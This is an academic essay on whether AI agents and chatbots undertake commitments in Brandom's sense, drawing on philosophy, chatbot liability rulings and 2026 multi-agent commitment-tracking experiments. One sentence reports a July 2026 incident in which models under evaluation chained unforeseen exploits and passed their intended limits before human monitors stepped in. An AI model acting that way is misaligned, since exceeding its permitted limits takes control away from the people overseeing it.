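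Fenoglio thinks these conditions hold however capable models become, and that greater fluency only makes them easier to forget. He uses them to redescribe familiar failures such as hallucination, a term that suggests the model had a belief that did not match the world. On his account, a model that invents a court case had no commitment that could turn out false. The reader expected evidence behind words that a statistical process had produced without any. He infers that better training alone cannot eliminate the problem, and that outside checks help by strengthening the reader's side. Training is no less important under this description, though, because a model that invents fewer cases leaves its readers fewer to catch, whoever has the commitments.

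### Standing as a position

Fenoglio discounts capability because he thinks undertaking a commitment requires a position in a practice, not a capacity. Others in the practice can challenge and sanction the speaker, who bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. No behavioural test can establish that something occupies such a position. A law student may know the law better than the judge but cannot sentence anyone, and passing another exam would not change that.

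Because his criterion is positional, Fenoglio can accept evidence that might otherwise count against his view. In 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed. He found a limited and very unreliable form of introspection. Fenoglio replies that even a reliable self-report would only show a causal link between a model's states and its words, and would not put the model in a position where others could hold it to the report.

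By this criterion, a language model isn't committed just because it talks like a committed speaker. But its behaviour still matters, because people who fill positions usually care what candidates can do. Governments appoint judges partly on their record as lawyers. That record doesn't make anyone a judge, but it is a reason to appoint one person over another.

Positions can also change. Fenoglio leaves open whether AI systems "embedded in future institutional arrangements" could meet his criterion, and rules out only that a model could meet it through its own improvement. His conclusion is therefore less permanent than it first appears. It depends on how courts, companies and offices now treat AI systems, and a critic would do better to study those institutions than benchmark scores. (Whether people could give an agent this standing simply by treating it as committed is a separate dispute.)

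### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

Fenoglio supports the criterion with an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein that the philosopher Saul Kripke later reconstructed. Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8. These numbers fit the rule "add two each time". They also fit a rule on which the *n*th number is

2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

The long product is zero in each of the first four places, so the two rules agree there. In the fifth place, "add two" gives 10 and the formula gives 34. Whether a pupil who writes 34 has made a mistake depends on which rule the pupil was following, and we can't tell that from the first four numbers. Forty numbers wouldn't be enough either, because a formula can match "add two" for forty places and differ at the next.

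Asking the pupil to state the rule raises the same problem about the pupil's words. The pupil has used "add two" in a limited number of cases, and those uses fit many interpretations. A further rule for interpreting the words would also need interpreting.

Something besides the pupil's past behaviour must therefore make 10 the right answer. On this reading of Wittgenstein, 10 is right because the pupil belongs to a shared practice, where a teacher can correct the answer and the pupil can defend it. A machine that prints 10 gives the same answer without taking part in the practice. The same problem arises for scorekeeping. A model might suspend a speaker's entitlement after every proper challenge in a thousand conversations. If none of those challenges concerned shipping containers, its behaviour would fit both Brandom's rule and a rule that makes an exception for them.

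Sambrotta applies the argument to language models using Brandom's criticism of regularism, the theory that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. Brandom objects that it removes the difference between being bound by a rule and happening to conform to it. Sambrotta thinks people make the same mistake when they credit a model with understanding because its output matches a competent speaker's. In his view, adults who correct a child treat the child as having undertaken a commitment and as answerable for it, whereas training only calibrates a model.

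The argument shows that no record of good performance, however long, proves that a model is following a rule. But the same is true of Ann, whose past behaviour also fits countless rules, so the argument alone doesn't distinguish her from the model. Critics also need the claim that people hold Ann answerable but merely adjust the model. That claim is easier to believe about training than about conversation. A user who tells a chatbot that the log is empty, and waits for it to explain itself, seems to be doing more than adjusting a machine. Critics need to explain what an adult's correction of a child has that this challenge lacks.

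### What participation would need

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, looks for the missing element in what speakers do when someone objects. In his example, a photo-captioning system that prints "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers conforms to a norm. A participant in the norm can also cite the norm as a reason, ask whether its conditions hold (the animal may be a large tabby cat), or dispute its authority ("Says who?").

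Such exchanges are common in ordinary talk. In one study that Schlangen cites, speakers of various languages tried to repair a problem of understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In another, about half of small children's early attempts to communicate led to some repair. Occasionally a court has to settle how a word applies, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. Schlangen doubts that a system could become accurate enough to avoid such exchanges, because there is often no single standard of accuracy. For example, people disagree about which plants are weeds.

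When Schlangen was writing, the language model GPT-3 was asked which of two objects in front of the screen was green and replied that green was refreshing and vibrant. He thought a system would go some way towards meaningful language use if it could maintain a coherent set of norms, explain itself in terms of them and react to corrections. Current models do a good deal of this, as even Sambrotta concedes. But Schlangen also says that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of its claims, and he concludes that the organisations deploying it must take responsibility for its "commitments" (his quotation marks).

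Kublikowski (2025) holds in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?* that participants must be conscious. He considers the objection that a chess program already has commitments and entitlements, since it has to make legal moves and may move when its turn comes. He replies that the program lacks consciousness and everything inseparable from it. This reply restates the requirement without defending it, and another of his examples counts against the requirement. Someone who signs a library's registration form becomes committed to not smoking in the reading room and entitled to use the books. A person who signs without reading the rules has the same commitment without being aware of it. Kublikowski could have answered the chess objection more simply by saying that the duty to make legal moves belongs to whoever entered the program in the match.

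These proposals require different evidence. Experiments can show whether a model has the conversational abilities Schlangen describes, but they cannot show that it occupies the position Fenoglio describes. Kublikowski's requirement is the hardest to apply because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

### The complaint about memory

According to an older complaint, models cannot keep score because they keep no record of commitments. Eppler and Heil, in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, trace this to training, which happens in large batches beforehand, and to the fact that nothing said in a conversation changes the model's weights.

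Eppler and Heil anticipate the obvious answer that the dialogue is in the context window, where the model can use all of it to produce its next words. They reply that, for Brandom, updating depends on a speaker's other commitments, so a change in one concept should change related concepts. In their view, this would require changing the weights, and a conversation does not change them.

But a record need not be in the weights, just as a secretary can keep the minutes of a quarrel without revising what she knows of the language. The numbers a model computes with its weights change with the text in the window, and its output depends on those numbers. If the window contains Cara's remark about the server log, that remark can affect how the model treats Ann's claim and anything that rests on it.

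The context window holds only a transcript, however, and the model has to work out the score from it. It may do this badly, or lose the beginning of a conversation that is too long for the window. Such failures would make the model a poor scorekeeper, but they would not show that it has no commitments, because people who forget their promises are still bound by them.

### Speaking through a proxy

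A proxy speaks on someone else's behalf. When a press officer announces that a factory will stay open, the company is committed to keeping it open and the press officer is not. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, describes several philosophers who explain chatbots this way. Philip Nickel wrote in 2013 that it was "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or assertion. He placed ultimate responsibility with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". In 2022, Green and Michel proposed that such systems produce proxy speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. One reason to look beyond the machine, given by Butlin and Viebahn, is that losing credibility is not bad for it and so cannot work as a sanction.

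Proxy assertion improves on the receiver version by giving the manager somebody to complain to. The company made a false claim when its agent reported that the document had gone out, and became answerable to the manager. The account also fits simple purchases. Löhr agrees that a customer who orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, has a contract with Amazon and owes Alexa nothing.

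But a proxy must speak for somebody in particular, and Sambrotta rejects the account because most exchanges with chatbots have no clearly identifiable principal. This objection is fairly easy to answer in an office, where the employer gave the agent its job and its access to the files. The engineers who designed the model would be an odd choice of principal, since they have never heard of the report. It is harder to find a principal when a general-purpose chatbot answers a stranger's question about the Thirty Years' War. The developer provides the service, but people do not usually suppose that it has vouched for each sentence. Proxy assertion therefore works better for agents with a defined job than for general-purpose chatbots.

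### Two rulings on chatbots

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide whether a company can disown its chatbot's statements. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

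Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the price of the flights and the reduced fare.

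Air Canada had to pay as much as it would have by honoring what its chatbot said. But the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on a failure to take reasonable care. It did not find that the airline had made a promise through its chatbot and broken it.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, came closer to the idea of a proxy on 12 May 2026. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's account of the case, describes a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments. When asked whether the company's two managing directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. The company admitted the error and changed the chatbot, but refused to formally undertake that it would not happen again, and a consumer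 association sued.

Aesthetify argued that the system worked largely autonomously. The court replied that this meant only that the company did not control individual answers, and that it could still influence the chatbot through instructions and a keyword filter. The court therefore treated the answers as the company's own conduct, not as that of a third party for which the company might have more limited responsibility. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

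Other authorities have moved in the same direction. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports another German case, in which the Regional Court of Aachen issued an interim injunction against Google over false claims about a senior hospital doctor in its search engine's AI mode. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a California law, enacted in 2025, that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. The law firm sees signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable, or liable without fault. That overstates the Canadian decision, which rested on a lack of care.

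These rulings give the operator version practical support, but legal liability does not establish who made a statement. An employer may have to pay for a false statement even though a human sales assistant made it. The legal duty is also not always owed to the person in the conversation. The claimant at Hamm was an association acting for consumers in general, not a patient whom the chatbot had misled.

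### The gap that a proxy leaves

Löhr's objection to proxy assertion starts from this difference between answering to the public and answering to a particular person. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible but no one is a suitable candidate. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 with examples such as a lift that learns from the traffic in a building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned to do.

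Many philosophers would call that an accident and inquire no further. Löhr thinks speech is different because its commitments are owed to the person addressed. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to the friend, but not to a stranger who overhears, to be right and to have a reason for saying so. When the speaker is a chatbot, he argues, its owner cannot always take its place.

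Löhr imagines a future Alexa whose manual says it will spend a year adapting to its user. The user tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, since a device that is still learning will make mistakes. Later, Alexa promises to buy a new product when it becomes available, but doesn't. Amazon can check whether the program works but cannot give the reason for the failure. Amazon owes the customer a working product, but Alexa's words seem to create a further obligation, which Amazon did not take on and cannot explain. Löhr thinks we must either extend the notion of responsibility to such chatbots or accept that they do not really speak and that we have no language for what they do. He prefers the first option.

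His examples depend on how much a manual can excuse. Air Canada could not escape liability by pointing to a correct page elsewhere on its site, and a court might likewise reject the defense that Amazon warned customers Alexa is still learning. A company that lets a negotiator settle the details of a deal is also bound by details it did not foresee. Similarly, if Amazon offers an assistant that makes promises to customers, Amazon could accept the obligations those promises create.

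The second option is also easier to defend than Löhr suggests. Sambrotta discusses a proposal that people treat a chatbot's words as props in a game of make-believe, responding as if a speaker had asserted them. He himself calls such outputs degenerate speech acts, which have the form of an assertion but nobody to undertake the commitment. Either description lets us talk about chatbots without treating them as responsible. But make-believe is less convincing for an agent that books rooms, since a manager who arrives to find no room has a real complaint.

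The remaining part of Löhr's objection concerns explanation more than obligation. If Cara doubts the agent's statement about the report, she can ask the agent, which may produce a receipt. The employer may know nothing until somebody investigates. In Brandom's terms, the employer is responsible for the claim, but the agent is better placed to defend it. Companies have the same problem with human staff, and usually send the question back to the person who made the statement. An employer could do the same with Cara's question without supposing that the agent has any obligation to her.

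### Exchanges that no person reads

Both versions are hardest to apply when agents talk to each other. Suppose the manager's agent asks a hotel's agent for a room, and the hotel's agent says it will hold one until Friday. Nobody at either company reads the exchange. On Wednesday the hotel's agent gives the room to someone else, and on Thursday the manager arrives.

Fenoglio says that exchanges between agents are meaningful as long as they belong to a larger system in which people eventually interpret the results. Taking people out of one step only postpones the interpretation. An exchange that people never read, take up or act on may have effects but has no communicative standing. He likewise treats the conventions that sometimes emerge among interacting models as stable patterns that become norms only when people take them up.

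Postponement raises a difficulty about timing. The manager reads the exchange on Thursday and complains that the hotel has broken its word. If the agent's words gained their standing only on Thursday, the hotel had no commitment to break on Wednesday. If the hotel was already committed on Wednesday, the manager discovered the commitment by reading the exchange rather than creating it. Fenoglio could reply that the hotel accepted such commitments in advance when it put the agent in charge of bookings. That is sensible, but it makes the hotel's decision to deploy the agent more important than anyone's reading of its messages, so it relies partly on the operator version.

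The operator version explains the hotel case well. Each company spoke through its agent, so the hotel owed the manager's company a room as soon as the hotel's agent offered to hold one, and nobody needed to read anything. This version has more trouble when both agents work for the same company. Suppose one agent tells another that it has checked the figures in the report, and the other uses them in a letter to the client. If both speak for the company, the company has made a commitment to itself. Since it is also the party owed, it can release itself whenever it likes, so on this account the first agent's statement binds nobody until the letter goes out.

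Yet the second agent needs to know whether the first had grounds for its statement and has since withdrawn it. Fenoglio can reply that people remain accountable for the outcome, as he says of the July 2026 incident in which models under evaluation at OpenAI chained together unforeseen exploits and passed their intended limits before human monitors stepped in. People had set the objective and the permissions, and they answered for the result. But holding people accountable afterwards does not help an agent judge which statements it can rely on while the work is going on. Somebody has to record which agent said what and on what grounds, even if the company alone will answer for the letter.

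## The case for treating commitments as public records

Since the 1990s, researchers who build multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners deal with one another, have worked on records of who said and promised what. Many treat a commitment as a public fact that depends on what the parties have said and on rules they share. If a hotel's agent says that the hotel will hold a room until Friday, the statement goes on the record. Anyone who can read the record can then work out what the hotel owes without knowing whether the agent meant what it said, or whether it can mean anything at all.

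### Checking an agent from outside

The early languages for messages between programs took the opposite approach. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) explains that standards such as KQML and FIPA interpreted messages through the beliefs and intentions of the agents exchanging them. Roughly, an agent could properly inform another that a room was free only if it believed this and intended the other to believe it too. Critics objected that nobody outside an agent could tell whether it complied. A customer who hears from a hotel's agent that a room is free can find out that the hotel is full, but not whether the agent was mistaken, and so followed the standard, or was lying, and so broke it. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, lists this flaw among the reasons the first generation of these languages died out.

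Outsiders can check a public commitment by comparing the message with what happened. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, judges commitments by the state of the world and not by what is in any agent's mind. People sometimes treat one another this way too. The highest bidder at an auction owes the price even if she never intended to pay.

Shared rules also determine whose words can change the record. In an example from *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, a football referee changes the state of the game by saying "foul". A player and a fan may share the referee's belief, but they don't have the authority to change the game by saying so. If the fan posts it online, the post can only inform or misinform readers.

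The objection to defining messages in terms of beliefs is weaker when everyone knows how an agent works inside. AgentSpeak is a programming language whose agents have explicit beliefs and intentions, so a definition that mentions beliefs refers to something a programmer can look up. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2011) gives belief-based definitions of messages for these agents, and concedes that the definitions formally apply only to them. A language model contains no ready-made list of beliefs. Even if researchers learned to read its beliefs reliably, a hotel probably wouldn't let every customer inspect its model.

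The argument shows that people can define and enforce commitments between programs without first settling what the programs believe, but it leaves open whether beliefs matter to being committed. A mental state can matter even when it is hard to check. Courts, for example, distinguish fraud from honest error although intentions are hard to prove.

### Commitment stores

The simplest public record is the commitment store. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed it in 1970 as a way to study arguments, and Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed it in 1995. Each participant has a list of the statements he or she has made or granted, and must be ready to defend them, though he or she may privately doubt them all.

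Henry Prakken (2006) set out rules for using commitment stores in a persuasion dialogue, in which two parties try to resolve a conflict of opinion. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adapts these rules for a platform where people and language models debate. In the table, *p* is any statement and *S* is a set of reasons.

| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Replies open to the other party |
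|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Adds *p* | Ask why *p*; claim the opposite; concede *p*; question *p* |
| Why *p*? | None | Give reasons (*p* since *S*); claim *S*; retract *p* |
| *p* since *S* | Adds *p* and the reasons | Ask why, concede or question any of the reasons |
| Concede *p* | Adds *p*, which the other party had claimed | None |
| Retract *p* | Removes *p* | None |
| Question *p* | None | Claim *p*; claim the opposite; retract *p* |

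Suppose Ann claims the report went out on Monday, and Cara asks why. Ann must give a reason or retract the claim. If she says the client's portal issued a receipt, this statement joins the first in her store of commitments, and Cara may ask why again. The dialogue ends if Ann retracts her opening claim or if Cara concedes it, in which case it enters Cara's store too.

These rules make challenges easier than Brandom does, because Cara can ask "why?" about each reason in turn without making any claim of her own. The stores contain only what people have said or granted. Ann's store contains "sent Monday", but not Ben's conclusion that the report was on time or Cara's that it was late. Retracting a statement removes only that statement, so anything Ann inferred from it and claimed separately stays in her store until she retracts that too.

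The rules are precise, but someone has to decide which move a speaker has made. On the platform, a language model classifies each sentence as a claim, a reason or another move, and then updates the stores. It also judges whether two differently worded statements express the same commitment. Here the rules are fixed in advance and the model does the bookkeeping. (How well models argue in these debates is a separate matter.)

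### Debtor, creditor and release

A commitment store works for claims, but a promise is owed to someone in particular. Singh therefore represents a commitment as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* owes the creditor *y* the outcome *p*. The context group *G* is the community whose norms apply and which settles their disputes. Groups count as agents, so a company can be a debtor. Later researchers often leave out the group and add a condition, writing C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome).

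The hotel booking shows how such a commitment develops:

1. On Monday, the manager's agent asks the hotel's agent for a room. The hotel owes nothing yet.
2. The hotel's agent offers to hold room 12 until Friday if the manager's company pays a deposit by Tuesday, and the other agent accepts. The record now contains C(hotel, company, deposit paid by Tuesday, room 12 held until Friday).
3. The company pays on Tuesday, and the hotel now owes the room unconditionally. If the company had missed the deadline, the commitment would have lapsed without any breach.
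4. If the hotel keeps the room for the manager until Friday, it discharges the commitment. If its agent gives the room to someone else on Wednesday, the hotel violates the commitment that day, even if nobody notices until the manager arrives on Thursday.

The last step avoids the problem Fenoglio's receiver version had with the same booking. The commitment existed on Wednesday because the agents' messages and the payment had created it, whether or not any person had read the messages.

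Singh distinguishes several ways in which a commitment can end or be transferred. The creditor or the context group can release the debtor. For example, the company could tell the hotel that it no longer needs the room, or a trade body could release all hotels from their bookings after a flood. The debtor can cancel only as the group's policies allow. A policy might let a hotel cancel if it finds the guest an equally good room nearby. Another hotel in the same group could take over the debt, which Singh calls delegation, and the company could assign the room to another firm if it had the authority.

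Whether a commitment has been kept depends on its exact content. In Singh's example, making the sky green is different from making it appear green to the creditor. Likewise, holding room 12 is different from listing it as held in a database. A program can easily check the database, so a careless designer may enforce the wrong commitment.

### What the record leaves out

Kibble (2006), in *Speech Acts, commitment and multi-agent communication*, connected this research with Brandom's account. Building on Singh's approach, Kibble proposed replacing its record with a deontic scoreboard that tracks entitlements as well as commitments, and distinguishes what speakers acknowledge from what hearers attribute to them. Kibble also outlined rules for updating the scoreboard after certain kinds of message.

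The addition matters because the debtor-creditor record does not include a speaker's grounds for a claim. Suppose one hotel's agent checks the bookings before saying that a room is free, and another hotel's agent guesses. Both hotels get the same entry. If a customer then reports seeing a "no vacancies" sign, Brandom's scorekeeper suspends the entitlement and waits for an answer, but a record of commitments alone contains no entitlement to suspend. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* provides a logic for both claims and promises, in which taking a position on a supposed fact is a dialectical commitment and owing someone an outcome is a practical one. A speaker's right to make a claim is separate from both kinds of commitment.

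Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, add grounds in another way. In their logic, a commitment can justify a statement for a particular agent, so one agent may accept a justification that another rejects. They also separate justifying a failure from explaining it. If a seller delivers late because a supplier sent no parts, that explains the delay but does not justify it, since the supplier may never have been obliged to send the parts, or the seller may not have paid for them. But a new justification in this logic never defeats an earlier one, whereas a good challenge in Brandom's account can defeat an existing entitlement.

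A single public record also assumes that everybody has seen the same messages. Chopra and Singh (2009) point out in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* that agents exchanging messages at different times observe different things, and so may disagree about who owes what. For example, a hotel may cancel a booking while the customer's deposit is on its way. They propose definitions, message patterns and mild restrictions on behaviour that together keep the agents' commitments aligned. This would not help Ben and Cara, who disagreed about a remark they had both heard.

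Kibble's scoreboard allows for such differences, but this somewhat weakens the original argument for public records. Outsiders can check a commitment that depends only on messages and shared rules. If its consequences also depend on what each scorekeeper privately believes, outsiders need to know those beliefs too. The parties can make their score more public, though less like Brandom's, by agreeing in advance which inferences count. For example, they can agree that a report is on time if it arrives by the date in the contract.

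### Three designs for language-model agents

Several groups returned to commitment records in 2026 to coordinate agents built on language models. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses them for teams without a central manager. When one agent asks another to do part of its work, a record tracks the request through nine possible statuses. It starts as requested, then becomes agreed when the other agent accepts, detached when the conditions for starting hold, and executing while the work is under way. It ends as discharged, violated, cancelled, released or expired. Only the creditor, the agent that delegated the work, can cancel or release the commitment, so the debtor lacks the power to cancel that it has in Singh's account.

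The language model decides whom to ask, whether to accept, how to do the work and what to do if something fails. Fixed rules check its choices against its role, the current status and the agreed terms. For example, they stop an agent from starting work that has only been requested or reopening a discharged commitment. The creditor must verify the evidence of completion before discharging the debtor, so the record still depends partly on an agent's judgement.

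Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of sixteen agents on Claw-Eval, a set of 300 practical tasks, and divided the tools among the agents so that none could finish a task alone. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the teams scored 72.8 out of 100 on the tasks, against 66.5 for the best rival method, and 82.8 for responsibility, against 72.6. The responsibility score averages the share of tool or environment failures that an agent reported, the share that led it to change course, the share of those changes that worked, and the share of the task that the team completed. The agents reported every failure and nearly always changed course, but only 67% of the changes worked. Without the nine-status record, the task score fell to 56.6 and the responsibility score to 47.8. The record helped these teams recover from failures, but the responsibility score does not directly measure whether an agent understands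 what it owes.

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft, each with information the other lacks. One agent might know that the order is for a crafting table, while its partner knows which of them should make it. A language model proposes a division of work, such as "I deliver planks, and you make the table and put it in the chest." Fixed code checks that the agents' plans fit together and creates two commitments. The first agent owes the planks unconditionally, and the second owes the finished table once it has received them. The code then checks the agents' inventories and the game world to see whether each has done its part.

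Small models trained for the purpose completed all 128 test tasks whether they used a compact code or ordinary language. The compact code cut the median time needed to form a commitment from 7.13 to 2.27 seconds. Zhu and colleagues also recorded whether agents kept their commitments separately from whether they completed the original task. Their results show that a record of who owes what can be accurate even when the agents have seriously misunderstood what was wanted. In one test, they altered the partner's feedback so that it called for the wrong division of work. The agents kept all 403 commitments they formed and delivered the product each time, but failed the original task in all 480 trials because the wrong agent had done the work. In another set of runs, agents failed 2,198 times after forming a commitment, and 2,181 of those failures happened because they faithfully carried out a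 wrong assignment.

*Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that represent different companies. In its running example, a buyer wants 100 units and will accept 80, and a supplier can promise 90. Their agents negotiate the terms with a logistics firm's agent, but an agent's "accept" creates no obligation by itself. Each company must confirm the exact text through its own systems. Fixed code then checks the confirmations and enters the commitments in a ledger.

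The ledger is most useful when plans change. Suppose a closed road delays the delivery, and the agents agree on a new date, but their proposal omits the buyer's obligation to pay after accepting the goods. The code takes the list of outstanding obligations from the ledger, not from the proposal, and rejects any amendment that leaves one out. The old contract stays in force until every required company has confirmed a complete amendment. In cases designed to test this rule, Wang and colleagues got the correct outcome 74% of the time with the rule and 32% without it.

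### Whose competence it is

When a program outside the model stores the commitments and enforces the rules, the model may not deserve the credit for good scorekeeping. The results of Nguyen and colleagues support this worry, because the same model did much worse without the lifecycle. But when a tool failed, the model often found another way to complete the task, which the rules could not have done. The scores therefore measure the whole system and do not directly show how much the model contributed.

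In their Minecraft experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that received a proposal with fixed code, and the code formed the same commitments from the same messages. If a commitment is only an entry on a public record, then the code owed its partner a crafting table just as much as the model did. Defenders of this view can accept that, since they never claimed that only something with a mind can owe anything. But the example shows that owing something in this sense is no evidence of being able to keep score.

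People rely on written records too. Ann may look in her diary to find out what she promised Ben, and a bank clerk does not memorise customers' balances. Using an outside record should not by itself disqualify a model from scorekeeping, but whoever uses a record must be able to do something sensible with it. A good clerk can tell when an entry looks wrong, find out what happened and explain why it matters. To credit a model with the same ability, researchers would need to give it a record containing mistakes and see whether it detects them.

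An experiment by Liu gives some reason for caution, though it tested for wrong answers, not wrong ledger entries. Liu gave one leading model an incorrect claim before it answered a question. The model adopted the wrong answer 54.2% of the time when it could not check the claim and 4.2% of the time when it could check fully. Liu treats the results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. The results suggest that a model's ability to correct a record may depend heavily on the means of checking its designers provide.

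The competence may also belong to an institution. A hotel can keep its bookings in order even if no receptionist, program or model knows all of them. In the contracts designed by Wang and colleagues, the debtors are companies, and a company that replaces its agent still owes what it owed before. Liu complains that earlier research on commitments never settled whose record it was, and assigns the record to one person, who remains responsible even when the agents change. Nguyen and colleagues assign tasks to the agents themselves, but add that this does not replace human accountability. The notation fits all these arrangements because it requires a debtor but does not specify who or what can be one.

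Institutions are also needed because records can be wrong. If the hotel's database loses the manager's booking, the hotel still owes the room, because the record only makes the commitment easier to check. Somebody must then have the authority to restore the entry. Singh gives that role to the context group, which for a hotel booking would ultimately be a court.

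## Whether being treated as committed is enough to be committed

A record of commitments can be wrong, as when a hotel's database loses a booking. It is less clear whether everyone who keeps score could be wrong at once, because Brandom explains commitments through the attitudes of the people who track them. If managers, clients and other agents all treated an AI agent as committed to what it told them, that might seem to be all there is to its being committed. Supporters and critics of the idea that AI agents have commitments first disagree about this inference.

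### From attitudes to statuses

It would be natural to explain Ann's commitment first and then say that Ben notices it. Brandom reverses the order, as MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, explains. Brandom starts with what Ben does when he attributes a commitment, which at first is just to be willing to sanction Ann if she fails to live up to it. The commitment is then whatever Ben attributes to her in this way. A short argument about AI seems to follow:

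1. Speakers have commitments because scorekeepers attribute commitments to them.
2. People attribute commitments to AI agents.
3. Therefore, AI agents have commitments.

There is a good case for the second premise. Löhr argues that we can't describe conversations with chatbots without implying that they make commitments. If a chatbot gives the wrong time for a film, its user will say that it made a false statement, and the word "statement" implies a commitment to the truth. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds a similar assumption in complaints about hallucination. People who complain presuppose that the chatbot presented something as a fact, and they worry less about falsehoods in a story they asked it to write.

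The first premise leaves out part of Brandom's account, in which speakers undertake a commitment by making it proper for others to attribute it to them, whether or not anyone does. In more sophisticated practices, it matters whether people would be entitled to impose a sanction, not just whether they would be willing to. Scorekeepers can therefore make mistakes. Suppose Ben overhears Ann reading an old email aloud, takes her to be saying that the report went out on Monday, and tells the whole office. Everyone now treats Ann as committed to a claim she never made. When they learn about the email, they will say that she was never committed to it, not that her commitment has just ended.

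People can also be wrong not to treat someone as committed. A manager may ignore a trainee's promise to check the figures, but the trainee is still committed to checking them. So users cannot give an AI agent commitments simply by taking its messages seriously, and a company cannot show that its agent has none by telling staff to ignore those messages.

This qualification raises a difficulty. Brandom set out to explain statuses through attitudes, but an attitude's being appropriate looks like another status. MacFarlane thinks the success of Brandom's project depends on resolving this difficulty. On Brandom's account, Ben attributes a commitment to Ann when he takes himself to be entitled to sanction her unless she is entitled to her claim. That explanation uses the idea of being entitled to a claim, which itself needs explaining. MacFarlane leaves open whether Brandom can explain it without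 circularity.

The circle matters most to philosophers who want to define meaning in purely practical terms. It matters less to people who only want to know whether to hold an agent to its word, because they already have some grasp of when a sanction is fair. But they cannot get the answer from Brandom's theory alone, because the theory makes an agent's status depend on whether it is proper to attribute commitments to the agent, and leaves that question open.

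### Commitments as entries in a score

MacFarlane also asks what a commitment to a claim is a commitment to do. It can't be a commitment to assert the claim and everything that follows from it, since the consequences are endless. It also can't be defined as an obligation to defend that commitment when challenged, because the definition would be circular. He concludes that Brandom's considered view treats commitments like strikes in baseball, which are not themselves obligations, although a batter with three strikes is obliged to leave.

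MacFarlane imagines scorekeepers who play Brandom's game but never use the words "commitment" and "entitlement". They write each player's sentences in a red column and a yellow column, which they update according to a rule book. A sentence that is in the red column but not the yellow one is grounds for a sanction.

Anyone can list commitments under an AI agent's name, but the list amounts to a score only if it affects what people may do next. If every complaint about those commitments goes to the company behind the agent, and the company has to put things right, then the agent's list may really be part of the company's.

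Brandom claims that inference is a good basis for a theory of meaning because inferring is something people do. MacFarlane's main criticism is that Brandom's rules for updating the score do not depend on whether a speaker based one claim on another. Suppose someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, and Tom answers that it is a red Winesap. A scorekeeper who thinks this is a good reason will restore Tom's entitlement, even if that reason played no part in his making the claim. MacFarlane concludes that inferring has no official place in Brandom's inferentialism, though he suggests that Brandom could appeal instead to scorekeeping, which is also something people do.

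The criticism matters in practice for AI. An agent may say, without checking, that the report went out on Monday, and find the receipt only after Cara objects. By Brandom's rules, the receipt defends the claim as well as if the agent had checked first. That is reasonable if Cara only wants to know about the report, since people may defend a claim with evidence they find later. If she wants to know whether to trust the agent next time, she also needs to know what it relied on when it spoke, and the two columns don't include that.

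### Commitment and obligation

Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to the traditional notions of obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this cannot be right. People are permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, but they can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as when they state a guess as fact. Permission and entitlement also seem to differ, because people may be permitted to do things they have no reason to do, whereas being entitled to a claim involves having a reason for it.

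One could reply by giving up the analogy and treating commitments as MacFarlane does, as entries in a score. The theory survives, but the word "committed" then means less than it seems to. People who hear that an AI agent is committed to a claim may think it has a duty, but it follows only that an entry belongs in the agent's score and has certain effects.

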